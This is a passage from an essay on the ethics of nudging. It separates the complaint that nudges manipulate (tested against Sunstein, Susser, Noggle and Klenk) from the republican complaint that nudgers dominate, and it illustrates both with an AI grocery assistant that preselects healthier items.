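# Manipulation and domination as two different wrongs in nudging

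## Nudges, AI assistants and the two complaints

A nudge is a change in the presentation of options that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing their incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). They also wrote about choice architecture, the setting in which people make a choice, which includes the order of the options, the wording, and the default, or what happens if a person does nothing.

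Governments adopted the idea enthusiastically, and critics soon objected. This report examines two of their objections. The first is that nudging manipulates people, because it steers them by bypassing or misusing their reasoning. The second is that it dominates them, because it subjects their choices to a power they do not control. Critics often raise the two together, and a defender of nudging who has answered one can easily assume they have answered both.

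In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) gives three stock examples of nudges. The first is the workplace pension. Employees who face a long list of retirement plans often choose none. Many more of them save if the employer enrols everybody and lets anyone opt out, since people tend to stay with the default. In the second, a doctor can tell a patient either that ninety of every hundred people who have an operation are alive after five years, or that ten are dead. The fact is the same, but the patient is more likely to agree after hearing the first. The third is a tax letter that mentions how many other people have already paid, which makes the reader more likely to pay.

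A tax, a subsidy or a fine is not a nudge, Sunstein (2024) explains, because each puts a significant material price or reward on a choice. He does count reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, use the word more narrowly. They exclude merely giving information or reasons, partly because doing so does not raise the worries that critics have about nudging. The tax letter is a borderline case under this narrower definition. It gives the reader true information, but the number of neighbours who have paid has no bearing on how much the reader owes.

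Thaler and Sunstein called their programme libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people stay free to choose otherwise, and paternalist because it aims to make them better off by their own standards. The label fits the pension but not the tax letter, which mainly benefits other people. Neither complaint depends on who benefits, because someone can object to the way a nudge works, or to the power behind it, and still agree that the nudge does good.

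### An assistant that fills the grocery basket

Imagine an AI assistant that fills a household's food shopping basket every Friday. Where the shop offers a choice, it preselects the healthier item, such as wholemeal bread over white or plain yoghurt over sweetened. The user looks through the basket before the order goes out and can change any item. Prices stay the same and every product is still on sale. The assistant's provider, the company that trains and runs it, wrote the rule for what counts as healthier and can change it.

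By the definition above, this is a nudge, similar to the pension default. Users can freely refuse the healthier basket, and many will leave it unchanged because that is easy. Unlike the pension default, this one recurs every week, and the provider can tailor it to one person or change the rule for every household at once. In 2020, Schmidt and Engelen identified "digital choice architecture" as a neglected subject, with phones, websites and social networks in mind. Companies there can collect data on users and test one version of a page against another, and they disclose few of the technical details.

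Products of roughly this kind are already on the market. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, has begun to roll out an assistant that puts together a personalised basket (PYMNTS, *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders*, 2026). General-purpose assistants do similar things through accounts that their users connect. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask", though in one of its examples a Dot waits for the user's approval before starting a refund request.

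Meta's rival assistant, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). People use it most for shopping (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026), and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Since November it has also been able to order groceries through the delivery firm Gopuff (Bussey, *Meta's Muse can now shop for groceries through Gopuff*, 2026). The imagined assistant therefore needs only technology that people already have, though none of this shows that any of these companies steers its users towards brown bread or anything else.

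### How the complaints became tangled

Many people feel uneasy about government nudges but, as Collins (2018) notes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, have difficulty naming the problem. Collins turns for help to *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), an essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. Hausman and Welch express the unease unusually well, and they express several versions of it at once.

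Hausman and Welch begin with two employers. One sets up a voluntary retirement plan and invites the staff to join, which gives them another option. The other studies the weaknesses in how the staff make decisions and designs a plan around them to raise contributions. Hausman and Welch think this push reduces the employees' autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation, to the extent that it is something other than rational persuasion. What the employees then do reflects in part "the tactics of the choice architect".

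Hausman and Welch consider a case in which subliminal messages work and a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" for an instant during popular television programmes. They compare this with a law that punishes drivers who do not wear seat belts. Although only the law is coercive, they think the message may be the greater threat to liberty, because it weakens people's control over how they weigh things up and decide, and because it is "so open to abuse". They add that calculated shaping of people's choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", even where the choices would have been just as flawed without it.

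The passage contains at least two objections, and possibly three. One is that people lose control over their own evaluations. This loss happens in a person between seeing the options and picking one, so an investigator could establish it by studying the viewer alone, without knowing who sent the message or what else the sender could do. Another is that the method is open to abuse. Brushing one's teeth is harmless, so this worry must be about what else the government might flash on the screen later, and whether anyone could stop it.

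The remark about imposing a will may describe a single act, in which the nudger's judgement replaced the viewer's on a particular evening, or a relationship in which one party is in a position to do this to the other. Schmidt reads it in the second way, as a worry about domination, which he calls alien control, but he admits that Hausman and Welch do not explicitly write in those terms. I think his reading is fair only with that admission.

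The seat-belt law helps to distinguish the two complaints, although Hausman and Welch use it for a different purpose. Like the subliminal message, the law imposes someone else's will, in this case the legislature's. It is also open to abuse, since a state that can fine people for one thing can fine them for another. But it doesn't interfere with the driver's thinking. She knows the rule, dislikes it, weighs the fine and buckles up. So if the subliminal message is worse than the law, the extra wrong must be either that it bypasses the viewer's reasoning or that a government that misuses it is hard to catch. These faults are separate, because a government could publish every message in advance and let an elected committee reject any it disliked, and the messages would still bypass the viewer's reasoning.

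The two complaints are probably so easy to confuse because concealment supports both. People cannot reason about an influence they do not notice, and they cannot monitor it either. Supporters of nudging also conflate the two. Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal advertising by governments even when the government announces it. In a passage Schmidt quotes, they call manipulation of this kind "objectionable precisely because it is invisible and thus impossible to monitor", which bases a charge of manipulation on a lack of oversight.

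Later writers distinguish the two complaints more carefully. Gingerich (2015) observes that philosophers find nudges unsettling because of the relationship they create between a government and its citizens, or because of how they affect people's capacity to deliberate. Schmidt and Engelen divide the broad worry about autonomy into four worries, and treat rational agency and the absence of domination separately. In the earlier article, Schmidt sets aside the manipulativeness of nudges to examine the power to nudge by itself.

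In the case of the grocery basket, the manipulation complaint concerns whether the user kept the plain yoghurt on Friday evening after giving it some thought or because the preselection took advantage of her tiredness. A critic pressing the domination complaint would look at the provider and ask who can change the rule, for what reasons, and what the user could do about it. The answers might be troubling even in a year when the provider changed nothing.

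### The reply that choice architecture is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging reply to much of this that options always come in some arrangement. A cafeteria has to put one dish before another, and a pension scheme needs a default for employees who never return the form. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, calls it "pointless to object to choice architecture or nudging as such", since on his account nature, the weather, customs and private business all nudge. He accepts that people may reasonably object to particular nudges and may worry about nudges by government.

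What Schmidt calls the inevitability argument starts from the premise that every choice is made in some environment that influences it. If nobody nudges people towards good decisions, the environment may well push them towards bad ones. Since some influence is unavoidable, it should be a helpful one.

The premise that choice architecture is unavoidable is hard to dispute, but it does not show that nudging is unavoidable too. Schmidt and Engelen point out that people can often avoid deliberate nudging. For example, an employer can require every new employee to tick yes or no, and a surgeon can give both the survival figure and the death figure. Hausman and Welch do not object to required choices of this kind, or to cooling-off periods, because these counteract weaknesses in decision-making without pushing anyone towards a particular option.

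They also concede that when framing and inertia would have shaped a choice anyway, a nudge arguably leaves the action no less the person's own. They accept that shaping must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. They also distinguish nudges that add a new distortion from nudges that redirect an existing one. The subliminal message adds a distortion that damages the viewer's judgement more than the laziness it is meant to cure. In the cafeteria, the nudge redirects an existing influence, since the position of the dishes would have swayed some of the students whatever the order.

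They still distinguish choices that someone shapes on purpose from choices that nobody shapes. Rain that drives people into the nearest café serves no one's plan, but an owner who moves the cakes to eye level makes the customers' behaviour part of a plan. Schmidt likewise argues that only an intentional nudge can impose one person's will on another. Hausman and Welch apply the distinction even to ordinary argument. A speaker's warm smile may win people over when the reasons are weak, but offering someone reasons still has a very different aim from setting out to exploit their inattention.

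The strength of the inevitability argument depends on which complaint it is answering. It has some force against the charge of manipulation. If an employee stays in the pension scheme out of inertia, the same inertia would have kept her out under the old rule, and removing the nudge would not make her more reflective. A critic therefore has to explain why it is worse for someone else to make use of her inertia than for it to operate on its own. The critic could plausibly start with intention, but pointing to intention does not by itself explain the difference.

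The argument that some default must exist does very little to answer the charge of domination, because it does not settle who sets the default or whether the people who live with it can get it changed. If anything, it strengthens the worry, because nobody can escape the power to set a default by asking to have none.

The distinction between intended and unintended arrangements is also less clear than the critics' argument requires. Once a cafeteria manager knows that the order of the dishes affects what people choose, leaving it unchanged is also a decision. Companies with something to sell have already designed much of the existing choice architecture, so, as Schmidt and Engelen argue, the alternative to one intentional design is often another.

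This is plainly so for the grocery assistant, where nothing corresponds to the weather. Software fills the basket by a rule that somebody chose. The provider could have the assistant repeat last week's order or start from an empty basket. Neither rule aims at changing what the household eats, so both still differ from what Hausman and Welch call "calculated shaping". But the provider may not be the only one arranging the choices. According to *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026), when Muse shops at Walmart, Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and shoppers cannot see how the ranking works. A user who turned off every healthy preselection would still get her groceries from a list that another company drew up.

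## The complaint that nudges manipulate

"Bypassing someone's reasoning" is a poor test for manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. Taken literally, the phrase covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis as popularly imagined. It leaves out guilt trips, which the victim may think about all day. If the phrase instead covers any influence other than a good reason, it includes dressing smartly for an interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. Philosophers have proposed more exact tests but haven't agreed on one. Four of their proposals are especially useful for judging nudges, and they give different verdicts on quite ordinary ones.

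### Four tests

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative "to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's powers of reflection and deliberation. On this view, manipulation comes in degrees. A subliminal advertisement is clearly manipulative, a sign warning of deer on a remote road clearly is not, and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage falls in between. How much reflection is sufficient depends on the question the person faces.

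The word "sufficiently" has attracted criticism. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that police officers may be justified in tricking a kidnapper. If they are, it would seem that they engaged his reflection as much as they needed to, and so did not manipulate him. But Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote to the 2015 article. "Sufficiently" refers to the amount of reflection, not to whether the trick was justified, so the officers manipulate the kidnapper even if they are justified in doing so.

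In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a chapter of his recent book, Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The change from "engage" to "respect" matters for nudges, because an employer can fail to engage people's capacity for deliberation without obviously disrespecting it.

In their own account, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision. The influence is hidden if she is unaware of it, or if the manipulator has undermined the assumptions that would normally have let her notice it. The manipulator must intend to hide the influence, which leaves open whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias, a low mood or a guilty conscience. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it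 is hidden and exploits such a weakness, although hiddenness is strictly the only necessary condition in their definition of manipulation.

Susser and colleagues illustrate manipulation with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, her friends keep putting fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. In another, different friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues think only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her, even though they moved her towards the choice she herself thought better. She could see what the friends with the martinis were doing and take it into account when deciding.

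The philosopher Robert Noggle looks at the target's state of mind instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of one of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Noggle's 2025 version defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention. Nagging or pressure may lead a person to act against her own better judgement.

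Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, turns from the target to the influencer's reasons for choosing a method. On his account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has to do so. He picks the method because it works, and would have picked it even if it had revealed nothing. Klenk calls this careless influence. A parent or a paternalist official may care very much that there are good reasons for what they want someone to do, but they still manipulate if they don't care whether their method shows her those reasons. Klenk does not regard all manipulation as wrong, and suspects that parents of young children are often entitled to it.

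### Whether the influence has to be hidden

Only Susser and colleagues make concealment a requirement for manipulation. Sunstein accepts that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because an ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

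That is a fair answer, but Klenk raises the harder objection that some manipulation is done openly. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues deny that blatant guilt trips are manipulation. In their view, the father has coerced his daughter if she cannot resist, and if she can, she has simply acted on a bad reason. Few people would describe what the father did in either of those ways.

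Klenk also finds it odd that, on the hidden-influence view, a salesman who plays on a buyer's vanity has not manipulated her if she sees through him. Whether he manipulated her would then depend on how alert she was, and the view might even encourage people to blame victims for failing to notice. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection by distinguishing successful manipulation from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman uses a manipulative practice whether or not it works. The guilt trip remains a problem for them. Concealment seems to explain why much manipulation succeeds, without being part of what manipulation is.

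Openness is therefore only a partial defence of nudging. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) replies to critics that nudges are generally transparent. If he is right, he has a good answer to critics who think manipulation must be hidden, but Noggle and Klenk would still ask what mistake the nudge induced or why the nudger chose it.

### The four nudges

The verdicts below apply the tests to plain versions of the pension default, the survival figure, the tax letter and a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. Some are the theorists' own, and others follow from their tests.

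| Test | Pension default | Survival figure | Tax letter | Food layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein: too little engagement of reflection | Arguable | Yes, mildly | Probably not | Probably not |
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No, if the employer announces it | Yes | Possibly | Only if the purpose is hidden |
| Noggle: an induced mistake | Not for those the plan suits | Only if the patient misjudges the risk | Not if the figure is accurate | Probably not |
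| Klenk: carelessness about revealing reasons | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |

These writers come closest to agreeing about the survival figure. Sunstein says that framing a problem "so as to provoke the desired response" triggers automatic processing without shutting out deliberation altogether, and he treats it as a lesser degree of manipulation. Susser and colleagues list framing among the biases that manipulators exploit. The patient presumably assumes that the doctor is just reporting the risk, and a doctor who picks the figure to win her consent takes advantage of that assumption. Klenk's test gives the same result for a different reason. The doctor does reveal a good reason to have the operation, since ninety patients in a hundred survive it. But if he chose the figure because it gets patients to consent, he would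 have used it whether or not it revealed a reason.

Noggle's test is harder to apply here. A patient who reasoned perfectly would respond to the survival figure and the death figure in the same way. Real patients don't, so at least one figure leads them into a mistake, but it isn't obvious which. The death figure may frighten people more than the risk warrants, in which case the survival figure brings the patient closer to a sound judgement. A doctor who gives the survival figure has induced a mistake only if the patient ends up thinking the operation is safer than it is.

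Theorists disagree more sharply about the pension default. It works largely because people do not deliberate, and retirement saving seems to deserve some deliberation, so by Sunstein's 2015 wording the default should be manipulative to some degree. Yet he argues in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) that most nudges are not manipulative, and that people will seldom have a convincing ethical objection to a nudge with a legitimate aim if it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. That judgement fits his newer wording better, since an employer who tells staff about the default and lets them opt out with a phone call has arguably respected their capacity to choose.

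Susser and colleagues discuss a default that works much like the pension scheme but has a different motive. Uber, the ride-hailing company, lined up each driver's next trip before the current one had ended, which made it slightly harder to stop work. Drivers could switch the feature off, but it came back on after every break. Susser and colleagues think this was not clearly manipulative, because drivers could see what was happening and would have felt pressured but not tricked. An employer who openly enrols her staff in a pension has at least as good a defence against the charge of manipulation, but an employer who mentions the enrolment on page thirty of a handbook, hoping that nobody will read that far, does not.

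Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, names the pension default and the cafeteria layout as nudges that raise concerns, because they seem to influence people without their awareness and do not appear to give them good reasons. He leaves open whether they are manipulative, and by his own test this is hard to prove of the pension default. An employee who stays in a plan that suits her has made no evident mistake, even if she gave it little thought, though a colleague with an expensive debt to pay off may have made one by staying in.

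Thaler and Sunstein approve of messages like the tax letter. Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping to persuade the other 10% to pay. Sunstein generally doesn't consider it manipulative to give people facts, though he adds that an institution can manipulate people by fixing their attention on one fact among many. Susser and colleagues find the message "plausibly manipulative", depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden even though the figure was true. This seems a little severe, since most people surely know that a tax office wants them to pay. But they may not realise that the office included the figure because people tend to follow the crowd.

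By Noggle's test, much depends on how the reader interpreted the figure. If she had thought that everybody cheats, the letter corrected a false belief. If she took other people's payments as a sign that the burden is fairly shared, she may have had a decent reason to pay. Klenk's test would depend on how the tax office chose its wording. Noggle quotes the political scientist William Gorton, who complains that the content of a message does not matter in experiments with messages that urge people to vote, since "all that matters is that the message 'works'". A tax office that tries out a dozen letters and sends whichever brings in the most money is careless in the same way, even if the letter it chooses happens to contain an excellent reason to pay.

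Sunstein acknowledges a gap in his definition, which can be seen in the cafeteria case. He says some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate liking for a food, and need no deliberation. His test therefore gives little reason to object to a manager who changes such a judgement by equally unreflective means, though he allows that this might be manipulation too. For Susser and colleagues, whether the manager manipulates the diners depends on what the diners assume. Everyone can see the fruit at eye level, but perhaps not everyone realises that someone put it there to make them eat more of it.

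Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, uses the cafeteria as a counterexample to Noggle's 1996 account. The manager wants the pupils to eat salad. He doesn't want them to form bad beliefs or choose for poor reasons, and if they do, that is at most a side effect. So on Noggle's account he is not manipulating them, but Klenk thinks he arguably is. Noggle could reply that this is the right result, since a pupil who notices the salad first has not attended to the wrong thing.

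Critics of nudging often overlook a trade-off between how many nudges a test counts as manipulative and how serious that charge is. Klenk's test counts nearly every nudge, because people usually adopt a nudge for its effectiveness, but on his account whether a manipulative nudge is wrong is a separate question. Noggle's test counts fewer nudges but makes the charge more serious. A critic who says that nudging in general is manipulative, and that this is a serious charge, is probably relying on Klenk for the first claim and on a stricter account for the second.

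### Why manipulation is wrong

In *Manipulation*, Sunstein separates defining manipulation from evaluating it, and allows that it may be right to manipulate a spouse who is taking serious risks with her health. He still thinks manipulation is presumptively wrong, and gives two grounds for this in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), another chapter of the same book.

The Kantian objection is that people deserve respect as agents who can reason. Manipulation, like lying and paternalistic coercion, deprives them of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. Another philosopher, Massimo Renzo, thinks that manipulators exploit a person's agency rather than bypass it,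 by making her own efforts to act on reasons serve their plan. He extends this to well-meaning manipulators. Someone who steers a friend towards the friend's own goal has still imposed the end that she should reach it, without leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

If Renzo is right, the employer's intention matters even where inertia would have kept the employee out of the pension anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with a crowded underground train, where passengers are bound to bump into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. He can't excuse a deliberate act by saying that some bumping was inevitable. But the example doesn't show that the pension default is wrong, because the man also harmed his rival, while most employees are glad of a pension.

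Kantian critics also have to avoid condemning acceptable forms of influence. If respect required people to influence each other only by unemotional argument, it would be wrong to ask someone how she would feel in another person's place, or to show her a photograph of a road accident. Critics could instead require only that an appeal to feeling help her see something relevant to her choice. The photograph may meet that requirement, but how close a dish is on a counter has little to do with whether it is worth eating.

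The other ground is welfarist, meaning that it concerns how well people's lives go. People usually know more about their own situation than outsiders do, and a manipulator replaces their choice with an outsider's. An employer knows that most people save too little, but not which member of staff has a debt at 25% interest. Although the surgeon understands the operation better, his patient knows better what she would give up for a few more years of life. Sunstein's welfarist ground hardly applies to the tax letter, since the reader is not deciding how best to run her own life.

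On this view, manipulation is less bad when the manipulator is well informed and well disposed. Sunstein agrees in the 2015 article, calling the norm against manipulation a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually works but sometimes goes badly wrong. A smoker who is desperate to quit might benefit a great deal from being tricked into quitting. Noggle reports an exchange that bears on how often nudgers meet this condition. Mark White argues that nudgers cannot know what each person's interests really are. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen answer that nudges are weak, so anyone with a contrary preference will resist. Their answer is much more reassuring about the employee who reads the form and objects than about the one with the debt, who never looked at it.

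The two grounds therefore support complaints of different strength. A welfarist should drop the complaint once it is clear that the nudge leaves people better off than any alternative would, but a Kantian can keep it. This is because the doctor who chose the survival figure to get a signature treated the patient the same way whether or not the operation was right for her.

### Nudges as reasons

Some defenders of nudges accept that manipulation is wrong but deny that nudges bypass people's reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy (2019) argues that many nudges give people reasons, and that a default can work as a recommendation. An employee enrolled in a pension plan by default may infer that her employer has looked into it and thinks it suits most of the staff. Advice from someone well placed to know is a reason to act, though not a conclusive one, and people rely on it constantly.

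A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine reached a similar position after giving up the view that human beings are partly rational agents and partly objects for manipulation, so that nobody could fully respect their reason. The writer now believes the mistake came from the dual-process picture of the mind, which defenders and critics of nudging share. It divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. If fast responses can also be responses to reasons, a nudge that prompts one does not necessarily bypass a person's reason.

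Levy's argument is persuasive for some defaults. People sometimes read a default as an endorsement, and they also consider the motives of whoever set it, which can lead them to choose against it. They would have no reason to react this way if defaults worked only by inertia. An employer who sets a default to convey advice also passes Klenk's test, because she chose it partly to give employees a reason.

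But the same default can affect people in different ways. An employee who thinks "they must have checked this" has taken advice, while one who hasn't opened the letter is enrolled without taking any. The food layout is an even weaker recommendation, because shoppers have learned that shops put what they most want to sell at eye level. A patient may well take the surgeon's hopeful figure as a hint that he favours the operation. If he means that, he could tell her so and she could ask him why, whereas hinting lets him advise her without having to defend the advice.

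Schmidt (2019) argues that nudges can support rational agency, which critics expect them to undermine. For example, someone choosing among forty retirement funds after a day's work is poorly placed to reason about any of them. A sensible default lets her concentrate on a question she cares about, such as how much to save. Similarly, a canteen that moves the cakes away from the till may help a customer keep to her earlier decision to avoid them.

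Rozeboom (2020) replies that improving someone's reasoning is not the same as treating them as a reasoner. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offered there for another purpose, illustrates the difference. A teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that makes her better at examining her own beliefs and choices. The class improves her reasoning, but the teacher treated her as something to steer when he could have told her what the class would do for her and let her decide.

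Rozeboom's point is a strong objection to any defence based only on results, and it explains why a patient might resent the surgeon's choice of words even after recovering happily and with a clear head. It is a weaker objection to the pension default. An employer who writes to her staff, explains why she has enrolled them and invites them to leave has done most of what anyone does when treating people as reasoners, and she has also spared them from choosing among forty funds. Giving people a list that nobody could reason about does little to respect their reason. The reply won't persuade a welfarist, who objected to the teacher's method only because such methods tend to turn out badly.

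Other defenders concede the charge but hold that the good a manipulative nudge does can outweigh the wrong in it. Noggle places Jason Hanna, Andrés Moles, and Nys and Engelen in this group. They are probably right about some nudges. Their view also commits them to preferring an equally effective method that doesn't manipulate, wherever one is available.

### A complaint about an act

Critics and defenders disagree here about how someone exerted an influence on a particular occasion. They dispute whether she concealed it, whether it led to a mistake, whether she cared about showing reasons, and whether the other person could take it as advice. None of these four tests depends on how much power she has or whether she could do the same thing again. The friends who posted articles about calories had no authority over the drinker. If they manipulated her, they did it using only a social network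 account and some knowledge of her worries.

People with very little power may have more cause to manipulate because they lack more direct methods. Children, for example, manipulate their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that manipulation by prisoners can be a low-key way of fighting back against a system that has taken away their freedom. A guard who falls for a prisoner's story can validly complain of being manipulated, even though the guard has power over the prisoner.

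## The complaint that nudgers dominate

The prisoner has a complaint against the guard as well, and it does not depend on anything the guard has told him. If the guard can cancel his visits or move him to a worse wing whenever she likes, he has to hope that she stays in a good mood, even in a month when she leaves him alone.

Republicanism, a political theory unrelated to the American party of that name, treats this dependence as a loss of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived it to correct Isaiah Berlin's view that people are free when nobody interferes with them. Pettit and Skinner reply that a slave whose owner happens to leave him alone is still unfree. The Romans called the relationship between owner and slave *dominatio*, and republicans define freedom as the absence of domination.

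### What domination is

Schmidt adopts the definition of domination in Pettit's book *On the People's Terms* (2012). Under this definition, an agent B dominates an agent A in a choice insofar as B has the power to interfere in the choice and A does not control that power.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts four ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A shop that stops selling plain yoghurt removes an option. A parking fine replaces free parking with parking at a price. Misrepresenting an option includes lying about it and manipulating how someone perceives or understands it. An offer that a person can turn down doesn't interfere with her, since it only adds to her options.

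The person must also be able to make the choice. According to Pettit (2024), *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, someone who lacks the capacity to take an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice. If a household can't afford fresh fish, an assistant that leaves fish out of the basket does not dominate it in the choice of fish. Poverty cannot dominate the household either, because it is not an agent, but it may expose the household to domination by a landlord or an employer.

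The degree of domination depends on how easily B could bring himself to interfere, how much he would lose by doing so, how severe the interference would be, and whether his power is lasting or brief.

Pettit's definition of domination in *Republicanism* (1997), which Dorothea Gädeke discusses in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, referred to a capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis rather than to control. By 2012, as Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". The older word can suggest a whim or a bad reason, and on that reading a nutritionist who sets a sensible default for sensible reasons would dominate nobody. Pettit still uses "arbitrary" in 2026, but he explains that he means something like "unchecked" and that readers who take it as a value judgement have misunderstood him. The diners have no control over what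 the nutritionist does, however good her reasons may be.

So someone can dominate without interfering. Pettit's standard case is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases. The slave gets what he wants only because the master allows it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit quotes the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Pettit also adapts Berlin's picture of a free choice as a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, anyone who walks through does so with his permission. An employer who could legally sack staff for their political opinions has the same kind of power over them, even if the employer has never used it.

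It also follows that someone can interfere without dominating. A woman who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on condition that he returns it at 24 hours' notice. When she asks for chocolate at ten at night, he refuses. He has blocked her choice, but on her instructions, and she can end the arrangement tomorrow. Simpson's version of the story uses a drinks cabinet, and it includes a friend who makes the owner wait out of irritation, or because he has decided that waiting is good for her. That friend dominates her, even though the cabinet stays locked for just as long.

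Schmidt adapts the cupboard example to nudging. One person asks another to serve her dinner on smaller plates and to leave fruit within easy reach. The helper nudges her every evening but does not dominate her, because she can call it off. Nudging is therefore compatible with republican freedom, at least in a case like this. Whether the same is true of nudging by a government or a large employer depends on what counts as control when thousands of people have to share it.

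### Control and consent

Pettit distinguishes three forms of control, which Schmidt explains with a horse and its rider. A rider who shortens one rein to turn the horse exercises active control. If the horse is already going the way she wants, she has virtual control even when she does nothing, because she would act if it strayed. If she doesn't mind where it goes, she has reserve control, because she could take up the reins as soon as she formed a preference.

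Employees who are content with their pension default may therefore control it without doing anything, provided that an objection from them would get it changed. If it would not, they are only lucky that the default suits them. Pettit also uses the image of a horse and rider to describe domination, with the dominated person as the horse. A horse on a loose rein may go where it likes, but it still has a rider who may take up the reins again, as Shand (2014) puts it in a review of *Just Freedom*.

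Control can also be indirect. Nobody needs to inspect every traffic regulation personally, so long as other people do it on their behalf and can act on what they find.

Consenting to a power is different from controlling it. If the woman had handed over the key for good, she would have consented to her partner's power and then lost all control over it. Likewise, a workforce that votes once for a nudging programme and cannot revise it lives under a power it no longer controls. Pettit applies the same thought to the state, which he thinks becomes legitimate when citizens share equally in controlling what it does, not when each of them consents to it.

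### The mandate to nudge

In 2012 the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff used this theory to attack nudging. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, he argues that nudging policies increase a government's arbitrary power over its citizens and leave them more exposed to interference they cannot defend themselves against. By republican standards, that exposure is enough to make them less free. He concludes that "the mere mandate to enact these policies decreases liberty". On this view, a government that set up a nudge unit would reduce its citizens' freedom even if the unit never nudged anyone.

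The argument depends on two further claims. The first is that a power to nudge is a power to interfere, which is far from obvious. A pension default removes no option and does not penalize employees for opting out. By Pettit's definition, it interferes only if it misrepresents the options or manipulates how employees understand them. The surgeon's choice of the survival figure may well interfere in this way, but a default that the employer has clearly explained probably does not. Schmidt reports that Pettit approves of nudging as long as it is not unduly manipulative or deceptive.

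Schmidt avoids the difficulty by counting any uncontrolled power to influence a person's life as domination. This makes the complaint easier to state but loosens the idea of domination. He also considers the worry that nudges are too weak to matter, and answers that systematic nudging could add up to a good deal of control if it spread to more and more areas of people's lives.

Grüne-Yanoff also has to show that the power is uncontrolled. If merely holding a new power were enough, a government would reduce liberty every time it gained authority to set speed limits or license medicines. There must be some reason why nudging escapes the controls that work on other powers. Schmidt reconstructs that reason as what he calls the transparency argument:

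- A. Whoever has the power to nudge people has a power to influence their lives.
- B. Such a power is alien control, or domination, unless the people subject to it suitably control it, directly or indirectly.
- C. They can control it only if the power and its use are suitably transparent.
- D. The nature of nudging makes suitable transparency impossible.
- E. So the people whom nudgers influence do not suitably control the power to nudge.
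- F. So the power to nudge is a source of alien control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of nudging has to reject one of them. Premise B is the republican theory itself. Premise C is difficult to dispute, since people can hardly correct the use of a power if they never find out about it. Schmidt therefore attacks premise D.

### Whether nudging can be transparent enough

One argument for D is that nudges stop working once people know about them, so a nudger would have to choose between secrecy and failure. Schmidt replies that early experiments do not support this, and that if openness does make a nudge somewhat less effective, a government should accept that.

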